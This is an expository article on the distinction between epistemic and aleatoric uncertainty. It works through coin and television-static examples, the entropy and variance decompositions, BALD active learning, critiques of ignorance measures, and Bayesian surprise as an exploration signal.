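# Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, and why an information-seeking agent must discount irreducible noise

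## Chance and ignorance as two sources of unpredictability

A prediction can fail because the process behind an event is random, so that even complete knowledge of the process would yield only probabilities. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers call this kind of unpredictability aleatoric uncertainty, or noise. A prediction can also fail because the predictor lacks knowledge that an observation could supply. They call this kind epistemic uncertainty, or ignorance. The distinction matters most to an agent (a person, an animal or a program) that can choose what to observe next, because more observation tends to reduce ignorance but does not reduce noise.

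### Two coins

Suppose an observer has two coins and knows that one is fair, with a one-half chance of heads on every flip. The observer knows only that the other coin has some fixed chance of heads between 0 and 1 and that no flip influences another, and considers every value of that chance equally plausible. The observer should give heads a probability of one half for both coins. One half is the fair coin's actual chance of heads, while for the unknown coin it is the average of all the chances the coin might have, since these are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

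Now each coin lands heads once. The prediction for the fair coin stays at 1/2, because the observer already knew its chance of heads. The prediction for the unknown coin rises to 2/3. A coin with a 0.9 chance of heads lands heads nine times as often as one with a 0.1 chance, so a single head makes a chance of 0.9 nine times as plausible as a chance of 0.1. Let θ be the unknown coin's chance of heads. The observer starts with a flat density of 1 over θ from 0 to 1. Bayes' rule multiplies this density by the probability of heads given θ, which is θ itself. Rescaling the result to total 1 gives the density 2θ. The new prediction is the average of θ under that density, the integral of 2θ² from 0 to 1, which is 2/3. After h heads and t tails, the same calculation gives (h + 1)/(h + t + 2).

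This yields a behavioural test: show the observer an outcome and see whether the prediction for the next flip moves.

| Flips seen so far | Probability of heads, fair coin | Probability of heads, unknown coin | Unknown coin after one more head |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 1 head | 1/2 | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| 5 heads, 5 tails | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.538 |
| 500 heads, 500 tails | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.5005 |

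In the last row, after a thousand evenly split flips, the observer again gives the unknown coin a probability of one half, but another head now hardly changes it. Before the flips, one half reflected ignorance of the coin's bias; now it reflects a bias the observer knows almost exactly. The two kinds of uncertainty can therefore give the same probability for a single flip, but they give different probabilities for several flips. Before any data, for example, the observer should give two heads in a row a probability of 1/4 with the fair coin and 1/3 (1/2 times 2/3) with the unknown one.

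A generator is a process that produces observations with particular probabilities, in this example a coin with a particular chance of heads. An agent's model class is the set of generators it considers possible, which has one member for the fair coin and infinitely many for the unknown coin. The agent's probabilities over these generators are called the prior before the data come in and the posterior afterwards. The predictive distribution for the next observation is the average of the generators' predictions, weighted by these probabilities. The figures 1/2 and 2/3 in the example come from predictive distributions. Entropy measures in bits how unpredictable a distribution is: 1 bit when heads and tails are equally likely, about 0.92 bits when heads has a probability of 2/3, and zero when the outcome is certain. Both coins start at 1 bit, which is all noise for the fair coin but partly ignorance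 for the unknown one, and a formula can separate the two parts.

Someone who must bet immediately on the next flip doesn't need to distinguish chance from ignorance, because the odds are even for either coin. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, a widely used survey, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) note that Bayesians often use a similar argument to justify working with a single probability. They reply that agents can often postpone or refuse a decision, or act first to reduce their uncertainty. A classifier may decline to label an image when its uncertainty is high, and a learning program may request the label of the example expected to improve it most.

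The distinction between chance and ignorance matters for exploration. To encourage an artificial agent to explore, designers often give it an intrinsic reward, which the agent computes for itself and which is separate from any reward for a task. If the agent is rewarded for surprise, it can go on flipping a fair coin forever and learn nothing. Researchers call any source of endless, unlearnable variety that can trap an agent this way a noisy television. An agent rewarded for learning would ignore the fair coin and flip a coin of unknown bias until it had a good estimate of the bias.

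### History of the distinction

The word "probability" has long referred both to degrees of belief and to the frequencies of chance events. *The Emergence of Probability* (1975), by the philosopher Ian Hacking, calls probability "Janus-faced" and sets out to explain this double meaning. According to Daston's summary in *The History of Emergences* (2007), Hacking argues that the modern concept appeared around 1660, when an older sense of probability, opinion backed by authority, merged with the idea that things in nature are signs of other things. Daniel Garber and Sandy Zabell cast doubt on this date by finding similar notions of evidence in ancient works on rhetoric and divination, and Hacking later acknowledged the force of their criticism. The double meaning is easier to confirm than the date. Daston lists four things that a 70 percent chance of rain might mean, including that the forecasters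 are 70 percent certain of rain and that rain fell on 70 percent of similar days in the past.

In Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn't Exist* (2024), the statistician David Spiegelhalter uses a coin to demonstrate the switch from chance to ignorance. He asks an audience for the probability of heads before flipping the coin, then flips it, peeks at it, covers it and asks again. Most people hesitate, then repeat "50–50". The number is the same, but it now reflects only the audience's ignorance of a settled fact, because no randomness is left. Sometimes the coin has two heads, in which case even the first answer rested on misplaced trust, because the audience assumed the coin was fair without knowing its bias.

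If chance and belief are different things, some rule has to connect them. David Lewis, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980), proposed one under the name of the Principal Principle. Let A be an outcome, X the proposition that the chance of A is x, and E any other admissible evidence. A reasonable initial degree of belief, or credence, C then satisfies

C(A | X and E) = x.

Credence should match the known chance of an outcome, provided any other evidence is admissible. Evidence is admissible if it bears on the outcome only through its bearing on the chance. Previous flips and the physical make-up of a coin are normally admissible, but a witness's report of how the coin landed is not.

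Lewis illustrates the principle with a coin that has an off-centre mass and has landed heads 86 times in 100. An observer who is still certain that the chance of heads is 50 percent should give heads a credence of 50 percent. Lewis grants that such certainty may be unreasonable, but uncertainty that rests on a known chance is "resilient", meaning that further admissible evidence does not remove it. After the same tosses, the observer of the unknown coin, who started with a flat prior, would have a credence in heads of 87/102, or about 85 percent.

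Another of Lewis's cases works like the unknown coin, but with only three possible generators. A person has a credence of 27 percent that the chance of heads is 50 percent, 22 percent that it is 35 percent, and 51 percent that it is 80 percent. Their credence in heads should be the weighted average, 62 percent. This credence is not resilient, because if the coin lands heads, Bayes' rule shifts weight towards the 80 percent hypothesis and the credence in heads on the next flip rises to about 68 percent.

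Lewis took chance to be a real feature of the world, but the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti did not. He set out a thoroughly subjective theory of probability in works that include *La prévision* (1937). He had to explain what someone could mean by a coin's unknown bias if the coin has no such property. His solution begins with beliefs about sequences of flips, which he called exchangeable if the probability of a sequence depends only on how many heads and tails it contains. The observer of the unknown coin has exchangeable beliefs about two flips, with probability 1/3 for two heads, 1/3 for two tails, and 1/6 for each of the mixed orders. A person could hold these beliefs without thinking about chance.

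De Finetti proved that anyone with exchangeable beliefs about a series that could continue without limit has the same probabilities as someone who believes in a fixed but unknown chance. For a particular sequence with h heads and t tails,

P(sequence) = ∫ θ^h (1 − θ)^t μ(dθ),

where μ is a unique distribution over values of θ between 0 and 1. The term θ^h (1 − θ)^t is the probability of the sequence if the flips are independent and each has a chance θ of heads, so μ plays the part of a prior over generators.

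Schwarz (2025) gives a short version of the proof in *De Finetti's Gambit*. Schwarz treats the observed flips as the start of a much longer series and first supposes that the share of heads in the whole series is known. Because order makes no difference, the observed flips then behave like balls drawn from an urn without replacement. As the series grows, each draw has less effect on what remains in the urn, and in the limit the draws become independent flips with a fixed chance. The observer's probabilities for the long-run share of heads become μ.

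The requirement that the series could continue rules out some exchangeable beliefs. For example, someone certain that exactly one of two flips will land heads has exchangeable beliefs about the pair, but no mixture of independent coins can reproduce them.

In the theorem, the two coins differ in the shape of μ, which is concentrated at 1/2 for the fair coin and spread evenly from 0 to 1 for the unknown coin. The spread represents the observer's ignorance, and flipping the unknown coin narrows it. Lewis and de Finetti disagree about whether θ corresponds to anything in the world. But after one head, both approaches give the probability of another head as 1/2 for the fair coin and 2/3 for the unknown one, so an agent can use the distinction without settling that disagreement.

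Whether objective chances exist remains in dispute. Schwarz argues that de Finetti's approach explains why outcomes should tell us anything about chances, which believers in fundamental chance find hard to explain because any chance other than 0 or 1 is compatible with any sequence of outcomes. The drawback is that two scientists whose beliefs have different symmetries could see the same data and yet one could assign an isotope a half-life of 42 seconds and the other 42 years. Schwarz's remedy is to class some priors as irrational, which gives up part of de Finetti's subjectivism. Spiegelhalter, more pragmatically, holds that outside the quantum world it is often useful to act as if objective chances existed. Costa (2026), in *What De Finetti Really Meant When He Said "Probability Does Not Exist"*, objects that this "as if" wording repeats an old misunderstanding, because de Finetti denied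 that probability is an objective property of the world but did not deny probability itself.

### The terms in risk analysis and machine learning

The terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" came to machine learning from engineering risk analysis, where analysts had a practical reason to ask which uncertainties further study could reduce. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber et al., 2023) traces the proposed division of total uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts to Stephen Hora in 1996 and to Armen Der Kiureghian and Ove Ditlevsen in 2009. Robin Senge and colleagues applied the distinction to medical decisions in 2014. According to *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2025), it became popular in machine learning after work by Yarin Gal in 2016 and 2017, including a 2017 paper with Alex Kendall on computer vision.

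Hüllermeier and Waegeman contrast a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person who speaks no Swahili may be as unsure of the answer as of the flip, but can look the word up in a dictionary. They also borrow an example from Meelis Kull and Peter Flach, in which a weather forecaster may be very sure that the chance of rain is 50 percent, or may give 20 percent as a best estimate from very little data. In the second case, the forecaster is less uncertain about whether it will rain but more uncertain about the chance of rain.

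Wide use has made the terms less precise. Bickford Smith and colleagues found that researchers have measured "epistemic uncertainty" with several different quantities, including ones based on variance, information and the density of the data. They also found that papers repeatedly confuse a model's predictions with the process that produced the data. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review that compares how physicists and machine-learning researchers use the terms, points out that even the verbal definitions come in two versions. One contrasts randomness with lack of knowledge, and the other contrasts irreducible uncertainty with uncertainty that more information could reduce.

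As a working definition, aleatoric uncertainty is the unpredictability that remains for an agent that fully knows the process generating its observations. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which process that is, and a suitable observation could reduce it. But Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) warn in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* that the same variability may count as aleatoric or epistemic, depending on the model class and on which features of the situation the model takes into account.

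## How predictive entropy divides into noise and ignorance

An agent that assigns probabilities to the models in a class can measure noise and its own ignorance separately, and the two add up to the entropy of its prediction. *probly* (2026), a paper on uncertainty-aware machine learning, describes this split as standard practice in deep learning, although it has drawn criticism. Most of the criticism concerns what the two numbers mean, not whether they add up.

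### Deriving the two terms

Let Y be the next observation, θ the generator, p(y | θ) the probability that the generator gives to outcome y, and p(y) the agent's predictive distribution. The surprisal of an outcome is minus the logarithm of its probability, here to base 2 so that the unit is the bit. For any outcome and any generator,

−log p(y) = −log p(y | θ) + log [p(y | θ) / p(y)].

The left side is the agent's surprisal. The first term on the right is the surprisal of someone who knew the generator, and the second is the extra surprisal that comes from not knowing it. For a single outcome the extra can be negative, because the agent sometimes assigns the outcome a higher probability than the generator does.

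Now average both sides, first over the outcomes that generator θ produces and then over the agent's beliefs about θ. The left side becomes H(Y), the entropy of the predictive distribution. The first term on the right becomes the average entropy of the generators. The second becomes the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between a generator's prediction and the agent's, which is never negative. Information theorists call it the mutual information between the observation and the generator, I(Y; θ). With E for an average over the agent's beliefs,

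H(Y) = E[H(Y | θ)] + I(Y; θ).

Machine-learning researchers take the left side as total uncertainty, the average entropy as noise and the mutual information as ignorance.

For the fair coin there is only one possible generator, so the agent's prediction matches the generator's, and 1 bit = 1 + 0. For the unknown coin, a generator with chance θ of heads has entropy −θ log θ − (1 − θ) log(1 − θ), which averages 1/(2 ln 2), or 0.721 bits, over θ from 0 to 1. The rest is ignorance, so 1 bit = 0.721 + 0.279.

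The same division works for variance. Count heads as 1 and tails as 0, and let m be the agent's probability of heads. The prediction error Y − m is the sum of Y − θ, which is due to chance, and θ − m, which is due to ignorance. Square the sum and average it. The cross-term vanishes, because Y − θ averages to zero for every θ, and what is left is the law of total variance:

Var(Y) = E[θ(1 − θ)] + Var(θ).

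This gives 1/4 = 1/4 + 0 for the fair coin and 1/4 = 1/6 + 1/12 for the unknown one. Ignorance accounts for a third of the unknown coin's uncertainty when measured by variance but only 28 percent when measured by entropy, so the share attributed to ignorance depends on the measure. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) extends the variance decomposition to problems with many possible labels by treating each label as a separate yes-or-no question.

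| Coin and flips seen | Total entropy (bits) | Noise | Ignorance | Variance: total = noise + ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin, any flips | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 = 1/4 + 0 |
| Unknown coin, none | 1 | 0.721 | 0.279 | 1/4 = 1/6 + 1/12 |
| Unknown coin, 1 head | 0.918 | 0.721 | 0.197 | 2/9 = 1/6 + 1/18 |
| Unknown coin, 5 heads, 5 tails | 1 | 0.942 | 0.058 | 1/4 = 3/13 + 1/52 |
| Unknown coin, 50 heads, 50 tails | 1 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 1/4 = 51/206 + 1/412 |

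After 100 evenly split flips, the unknown coin's noise term has risen from 0.721 to 0.993 bits, although the coin itself has not changed. The term can change because it is the agent's current estimate of the noise, averaged over all the coins the agent still considers possible. A hundred heads in a row would have lowered it to about 0.07 bits.

### The same number as information about the generator

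Bayes' rule can be written as p(y | θ) / p(y) = p(θ | y) / p(θ). The ignorance term is the average logarithm of the left-hand ratio, so it is also the average logarithm of the right-hand one, which gives

I(Y; θ) = H(θ) − E[H(θ | y)],

where the last average runs over the outcomes the agent expects. Mutual information is therefore also the amount by which the agent expects the entropy of its beliefs about the generator to fall.

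A separate calculation for the unknown coin confirms this. The flat density from 0 to 1 has an entropy of 0 bits. After a head, the density becomes 2θ, which has an entropy of −0.279 bits (the entropy of a density can be negative). After a tail, it becomes the mirror image, which has the same entropy. Entropy falls by 0.279 bits in either case, matching the figure already obtained from the predictions.

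With other beliefs, the change in entropy depends on the outcome, and entropy may even rise. Suppose an agent is 90 percent sure that a coin's chance of heads is 0.9 and otherwise thinks it is 0.1. A tail leaves it with even odds between the two, which raises the entropy of its beliefs from 0.469 bits to 1. A head lowers it to 0.095. Because heads is much more likely, the agent still expects a fall of 0.211 bits. Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer (2010), in *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction*, state generally that a particular sample can raise or lower entropy, but the average reduction is never negative and is zero only if the sample and the generator are independent.

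The measure is older than its use in machine learning. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, applied Claude Shannon's theory of communication to the design of experiments meant to gain knowledge about the world rather than to reach a decision. MacKay (1992), in *Information-based objective functions for active data selection*, extended the approach to learning programs that choose their own data, and noted that it allows an experiment to be designed without considering what decisions someone may later base on it. MacKay derived three criteria for choosing data, one for each of three things an agent might want information about. All three assume that the model class is correct, which MacKay thought might be their main weakness. For example, an agent that is wrongly certain a coin is fair will compute zero ignorance however often the coin lands heads.

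Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, made the criterion easier to compute. They studied active learning, in which a program chooses which examples someone should label. To calculate the expected fall in entropy directly, the program must update its beliefs for every candidate example and every label it might receive. It must then measure the entropy of beliefs over parameters that may number in the thousands, or be infinite in number. Because mutual information is symmetric, the program can calculate

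H(Y | x) − E[H(Y | x, θ)]

for each candidate example x instead. Both entropies concern only the label, and one set of beliefs serves for all the candidates. Houlsby and colleagues named the method Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, or BALD, because it picks the example on which the agent is unsure overall while its individual generators are confident and contradict one another.

### A choice between two flips

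Suppose an agent can flip either coin and always chooses the one with the higher total entropy. Both coins start at 1 bit. If the agent breaks the tie by flipping the unknown coin and gets heads, that coin's total entropy falls to 0.918 bits while the fair coin's stays at 1, so the agent switches to the fair coin. Flipping the fair coin changes neither value, so the agent never switches back and learns nothing more.

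An agent using BALD compares 0.197 bits for the unknown coin with zero for the fair one and flips the unknown coin again. It would still do so after 100 evenly split flips, when the expected gain is only 0.007 bits, unless each flip carried a penalty.

Houlsby and colleagues saw the same contrast in classification, using an artificial dataset with a block of noisy points on the boundary between two classes. Maximum entropy sampling, which selects points by total entropy alone, did poorly because it ignores what the model has learned about the noise. A committee of models that voted on each label also did poorly, because votes discard how confident each member is. BALD did well on this dataset. Across all their classification data, the other methods needed more labelled examples on average than BALD to reach 97.5 percent of the performance achievable with the whole pool of examples.

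On many of the real datasets, maximum entropy sampling matched BALD even though it ignores noise. Houlsby and colleagues took this as a sign that those datasets contain little noise. Without noise, the second entropy is zero and the two methods are the same.

### What a measure of ignorance should do

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, raised the best-known objections. They accept the identity as mathematics and dispute the reading of its terms as noise and ignorance. They list properties that such measures should have:

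- No measure is ever negative.
- Ignorance is zero when the agent knows the generator.
- Ignorance and total uncertainty are greatest when beliefs about the generator are flat.
- Ignorance and total uncertainty grow when beliefs spread out around the same average.
- Noise and total uncertainty grow when beliefs shift towards even odds without changing shape.
- Ignorance stays the same when beliefs shift without changing shape.

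Wimmer and colleagues' main numerical example compares the unknown coin with a trick coin that is equally likely to be two-headed or two-tailed. Both have 1 bit of total entropy. The ignorance term is 0.279 bits for the unknown coin but the full 1 bit for the trick coin, because either version of the trick coin is perfectly predictable. Wimmer and colleagues argue that this order should be reversed, since someone who has narrowed the possibilities to two surely knows more than someone with a flat prior. They conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses more than lack of knowledge.

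The figures measure only how much an agent can expect to learn from the next flip. One flip reveals everything about the trick coin but little about the unknown coin. Over a longer series the order reverses, because the trick coin provides no new information after its first flip, while the expected information from the unknown coin grows without limit, reaching 0.476 bits after two flips and 1.03 after seven. Mutual information with a single observation is thus a good measure of what an agent can learn from that observation, but a poor measure of everything the agent doesn't know.

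Two items on the list also conflict. Suppose we replace a coin whose chance of heads is θ with a two-headed coin with probability θ, or a two-tailed coin otherwise. This spreads beliefs out without changing the average chance of heads. Doing it to every coin in the flat prior produces exactly the trick coin. Any measure that strictly grows with every such spread must therefore assign more ignorance to the trick coin than to the unknown coin, so it cannot be greatest for flat beliefs.

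Mutual information meets the requirement about spreading, although Wimmer and colleagues also report that it fails. Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026) repeat their claim in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*. The supporting example moves from an even mix of chances 0.45 and 0.95 to a flat prior, which changes the average from 0.70 to 0.50. When the average stays the same, so does the total entropy. The noise term can then only fall, because the entropy curve bends downwards, so the ignorance term can only rise. Total entropy fails the strict version of the requirement because it depends only on the average.

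Wimmer and colleagues are right that the ignorance term changes when beliefs shift without changing their spread, but the effect is smaller than they state. They compare beliefs spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.7 with beliefs spread evenly from 0.45 to 0.85, and report ignorance terms of 0.04 and 0.08 bits. Direct integration gives 0.039 and 0.043. The second term is larger because the entropy curve bends more sharply towards its ends, where an error of a given size in the chance of heads adds more bits of loss. An agent scored in bits therefore has reason to care about the difference.

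### Other measures

Grünefeld and colleagues prefer the variance version and say it avoids these violations. It passes the shift test, because shifting a distribution doesn't change its variance. But it doesn't give flat beliefs the highest epistemic uncertainty, because the variance of θ is 1/12 for the unknown coin and 1/4 for the trick coin.

Another family of measures compares generators with one another instead of with their average. The agent draws pairs of generators at random from its posterior, measures how far apart each pair's predictions are, and averages the results. Gillis and Trappenberg's survey compares these pairwise measures with the entropy split, including one version based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence and one on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is symmetric and bounded. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) proposes a different measure, half the sum over outcomes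 of the variance in each outcome's probability divided by its mean, which shows how much each outcome contributes to the ignorance. Mutual information is close to this quantity when beliefs are narrow. The paper reports that its measure also fails the test of shifts.

| Measure of ignorance | Unknown coin | Two-headed or two-tailed coin |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.279 bits | 1 bit |
| Variance of θ | 1/12 | 1/4 |
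| Average pairwise Kullback–Leibler divergence | 0.721 bits | infinite |
| Average pairwise Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.148 bits | 0.5 bits |
| Variance over mean | 0.240 bits | 0.721 bits |

All five measures rank the trick coin above the unknown coin. Ranking the unknown coin higher requires a different idea of ignorance, and Wimmer and colleagues suggest that a probability distribution may be the wrong way to represent it. A flat prior is the same whether the agent knows nothing about a coin or knows that it was drawn from a bag in which all biases are equally common. Some researchers therefore use credal sets, which are unweighted sets of probability distributions. Wimmer and colleagues warn that splitting uncertainty into parts is not necessarily simpler with credal sets.

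Continuous outcomes cause a separate difficulty, because their entropy can be negative and depends on the units. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres has an entropy of −1.27 bits, while the same noise measured in centimetres has an entropy of 5.37 bits. *On the QUEST for Uncertainty Quantification via Highest Density Regions* (2026) counts the negative values as a violation of the first requirement on the list. The total and the noise term are both affected, but their difference, the mutual information, is never negative and, as Ebrahimi and colleagues note, does not depend on the units.

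### The noise term as an estimate

The rise from 0.721 to 0.993 bits in the coin table illustrates another objection by Wimmer and colleagues. Before any flips, the agent knows only that the true noise is between 0 and 1 bit. An estimate of 0.721 implies more knowledge than that, and it is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the true value. They also question whether noise and ignorance should add up to total uncertainty. If a fully ignorant agent ought to have the maximum of both total uncertainty and ignorance, on the same scale, nothing is left over for noise, even when the coin is noisy.

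Wimmer and colleagues tested how the terms behave when a program learns from images, using several neural networks to approximate the posterior. They expected that with more training images, ignorance would fall and the noise term would rise towards its true value. In three of four cases, the noise term instead started high and fell. For ten networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, it fell from 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1 with 1 percent of the training images to 0.05 with all of them. The photographs were equally clear in both cases, so most of the 0.71 must have been ignorance mislabelled as noise. This is partly because ten half-trained networks approximate a posterior only crudely.

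Approximation can also make the identity itself fail. Grünefeld and colleagues point out that both the entropy and the variance split require the agent's prediction to be the average of its generators' predictions. Many programs instead predict from a single best-fitting set of parameters, so their terms need not add up to the total.

### A poor estimate that guides well

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* distinguishes two quantities that the ignorance term might estimate. One is how much the entropy of the agent's predictions would fall if it had unlimited data. The other is how much the next observation will reveal about the generator, averaged over the true probabilities of the outcomes instead of the agent's own.

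For the first flip of the unknown coin, the ignorance term is 0.279 bits. Whatever the coin's bias, the flip lowers the entropy of the agent's beliefs by exactly this amount, whether it lands heads or tails. The long-run fall in predictive entropy can be very different, because 0.279 bits is only its average over all possible biases. Predictive entropy starts at 1 bit and ends at 1 bit if the coin is fair, but falls to zero if the coin is two-headed.

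Bickford Smith and colleagues simulated a fair coin, with an agent uncertain of its bias, and a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance. They gave the agent between 1 and 1,000 observations and repeated each run 50 times. BALD estimated the information in the next observation more accurately than the long-run fall in predictive entropy, and both errors shrank with more data. In separate active-learning experiments, total predictive entropy tended to estimate the long-run fall better than BALD did, but choosing data by BALD produced better classifiers. They suggest that BALD succeeds because the best choice of the next example depends mainly on what that example will teach and little on the distant future, though they don't claim that this holds in every setting.

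BALD can still favor observations that do little to improve predictions, because it seeks information about the generator. Ebrahimi and colleagues prove that, when observations are independent given the generator, data never carry more information about a future observation than about the generator. One flip of the unknown coin provides 0.279 bits of information about its bias but lowers the expected entropy of the next flip by only 0.082 bits. An agent may also learn about parameters that are irrelevant to the cases it will face. Bickford Smith and colleagues report that methods that directly target the predictions of interest can outperform BALD.

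### Starting from a loss

When measures of uncertainty disagree, we can choose between them based on the agent's purpose. Bickford Smith and colleagues define uncertainty as the loss an agent expects when it acts as well as its beliefs allow. If the agent must state a probability for each outcome, and its loss is the surprisal of what happens, its expected loss is the entropy. If it must name one number, and its loss is the squared error, its expected loss is the variance. *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) similarly interprets the ignorance terms as the expected reduction in each kind of loss. Learning the unknown coin's bias would reduce the expected squared error by 1/12, from 1/4 to 1/6.

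In *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026) go further and argue that researchers should derive uncertainty measures from a choice of loss instead of defending them with axioms. On this view, the entropy and variance measures are compatible because they come from different losses. Alamri and colleagues suppose that outcomes come from the agent's own generators and measure the average surprisal of those outcomes under the true distribution. This average is the sum of the familiar noise and ignorance terms and a third term, which they call bias, that measures the divergence between the agent's prediction and the truth.

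Before any flips of the unknown coin, the noise term is 0.721 bits and the ignorance term is 0.279 bits, whatever the true chance of heads. The bias term is zero if the coin is fair and 0.737 bits if its chance of heads is 0.9. The agent can compute noise and ignorance from its own beliefs, but it would need to know the true chance of heads to compute the bias.

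## Surprise, belief change and information gain

In everyday speech, an event can be surprising because it was improbable or because it changes someone's mind. The two often go together, but not when an observer watches flips of a coin known to be fair. Each outcome has a probability of only one half, and none changes what the observer believes about the coin. Researchers disagree about which of these "surprise" should mean. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) sorts 18 mathematical definitions into four groups, according to whether they measure a failed prediction, a likely change in the environment, a mismatch corrected for confidence, or a change in belief.

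Three quantities matter for exploration. Surprisal measures how improbable an observation was, Bayesian surprise measures how far it moved the agent's beliefs, and expected information gain is the Bayesian surprise the agent expects from an observation it has not yet made.

### Definitions

The surprisal of an outcome y is, as before, −log p(y), where p(y) is the probability that the agent gave to y.

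Bayesian surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the agent's posterior over generators from its prior:

B(y) = ∫ p(θ | y) log [p(θ | y) / p(θ)] dθ.

It is zero if the observation leaves the agent's beliefs as they were, and it is never negative.

Expected information gain is the average of the Bayesian surprise B(y) over possible outcomes, weighted by the agent's probability p(y) for each. It equals the mutual information between the observation and the generator, which is the ignorance term in the split of predictive entropy. An agent choosing what to observe has to rely on this average. *Novelty or Surprise?* (Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre, 2013) points out that Bayesian surprise is a result of learning, not its cause, so the agent can compute it only after updating its beliefs.

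Modirshanechi and colleagues note that surprisal depends only on the probability the agent gives the outcome, whereas Bayesian surprise depends on the agent's whole distribution of beliefs. The first flip of either coin therefore has a surprisal of 1 bit, but its Bayesian surprise is zero for the fair coin and 0.279 bits for the unknown one.

After the unknown coin has landed heads once, the figures for the next flip depend on the outcome:

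| Second flip of the unknown coin | Probability | Surprisal (bits) | Bayesian surprise | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 2/3 | 0.585 | 0.104 | 0.481 |
| Tails | 1/3 | 1.585 | 0.383 | 1.202 |
| Weighted average | | 0.918 | 0.197 | 0.721 |

The remainder is the surprisal that the outcome would still have for someone who knew the generator, averaged over the agent's updated beliefs:

−log p(y) = B(y) − ∫ p(θ | y) log p(y | θ) dθ.

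This follows from Bayes' rule. *Modeling the arousal potential of epistemic emotions using Bayesian information gain* uses the same equation in a model of emotions such as curiosity, and calls the remainder "perceived uncertainty". When each outcome has its own probability, as with heads and tails, the remainder cannot be negative, so Bayesian surprise never exceeds surprisal. The averages in the bottom row match the values found earlier for this coin. Average surprisal is the total predictive entropy, which includes both ignorance and noise. Average Bayesian surprise is only the ignorance, and the average remainder is the noise.

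Bayesian surprise also differs from a fall in uncertainty. The agent in the earlier example is 90 percent sure that a coin's chance of heads is 0.9, and otherwise thinks it is 0.1. A tail raises the entropy of its beliefs but has a Bayesian surprise of 0.737 bits, while a head lowers the entropy but has a Bayesian surprise of only 0.096 bits. The two measures have the same average over possible outcomes, so an agent can use either to choose a flip. But if the agent rewards itself after each flip, Bayesian surprise gives the larger reward for a tail, which contradicts its beliefs, and the fall in entropy gives the larger reward for a head, which confirms them.

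### Two television channels

Suppose a television has two channels that use the same 1,024 images. One shows static, with each frame drawn independently and uniformly at random from these images. The other plays one of 1,024 fixed loops, each beginning with a different image. The viewer knows all this and has memorised the loops, but considers each loop equally likely to be the one playing.

On both channels, the first frame has a probability of 1/1,024 and so a surprisal of 10 bits. On the static channel, it changes no beliefs, because the viewer already knows how the frames arise. On the loop channel, it identifies the loop, so the viewer's probability for that loop rises from 1/1,024 to 1. This is a Bayesian surprise of 10 bits, and the viewer can then predict every later frame with certainty.

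| Frames watched | Static: total surprisal (bits) | Static: total Bayesian surprise | Loop: total surprisal | Loop: total Bayesian surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 100 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

A viewer who measured only surprisal could not tell the channels apart before the first frame and would favour static from then on. Simulated agents behave similarly. In Aslanides's *AIXIJS* (2016), agents that sought entropy got stuck on noise, while one that sought information gain kept exploring.

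Reversing the two distributions in the divergence, so that the average is taken over the prior instead of the posterior, would make the loop's first frame infinitely surprising, because that frame rules out 1,023 loops the viewer had thought possible.

On the loop channel, surprisal equals Bayesian surprise at every frame, as it does whenever each hypothesis fixes exactly what the agent will observe, with no noise. *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing* (Zarcone, van Schijndel and colleagues, 2016) cites a result of this kind by Roger Levy, that the surprisal of a word equals the divergence between a listener's beliefs about the whole utterance before and after hearing it. This holds because a complete utterance already contains the word and so determines what the listener hears.

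The same reasoning could make static look informative. If the viewer's hypotheses were complete sequences of future frames, each frame of static would eliminate all but one in 1,024 of them, and Bayesian surprise would stay at 10 bits per frame indefinitely. Bayesian surprise excludes noise only if the beliefs are about the process that generates the frames, not about the frames themselves.

A viewer who did not know the frequencies of the images would learn something from static at first, as the observer of the unknown coin does from early flips, but would learn less over time. Baldi and Itti (2010), in *Of bits and wows*, report that Bayesian surprise declines in inverse proportion to the number of examples. The ignorance figures for the unknown coin roughly follow this rule.

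### Television snow and human gaze

The channels are a simplified version of an example that Laurent Itti and Pierre Baldi used to explain Bayesian surprise. In *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention* (2009), they hold that an observation, however rare, is surprising only if it substantially changes an observer's beliefs. Their example is television snow, the random dots on an untuned screen. As Zarcone and colleagues explain, snow is very surprising when it first appears, because it suggests a malfunction. Once the viewer accepts that explanation, the dots remain unpredictable but no longer change any belief. Itti and Baldi call snow "the most boring of all television programs" in the long term, although it carries the most information in Claude Shannon's sense.

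Suppose a viewer of the loop channel has identified the loop and gives a probability of 1/1,024 to static replacing it from the next frame onwards. If the next image does not fit the loop, its surprisal is 20 bits. Ten of these bits are Bayesian surprise, because the viewer becomes certain that static has replaced the loop, which had seemed very unlikely. The other 10 are noise, because static could have produced any of the images. Each later frame has a surprisal of 10 bits and no Bayesian surprise.

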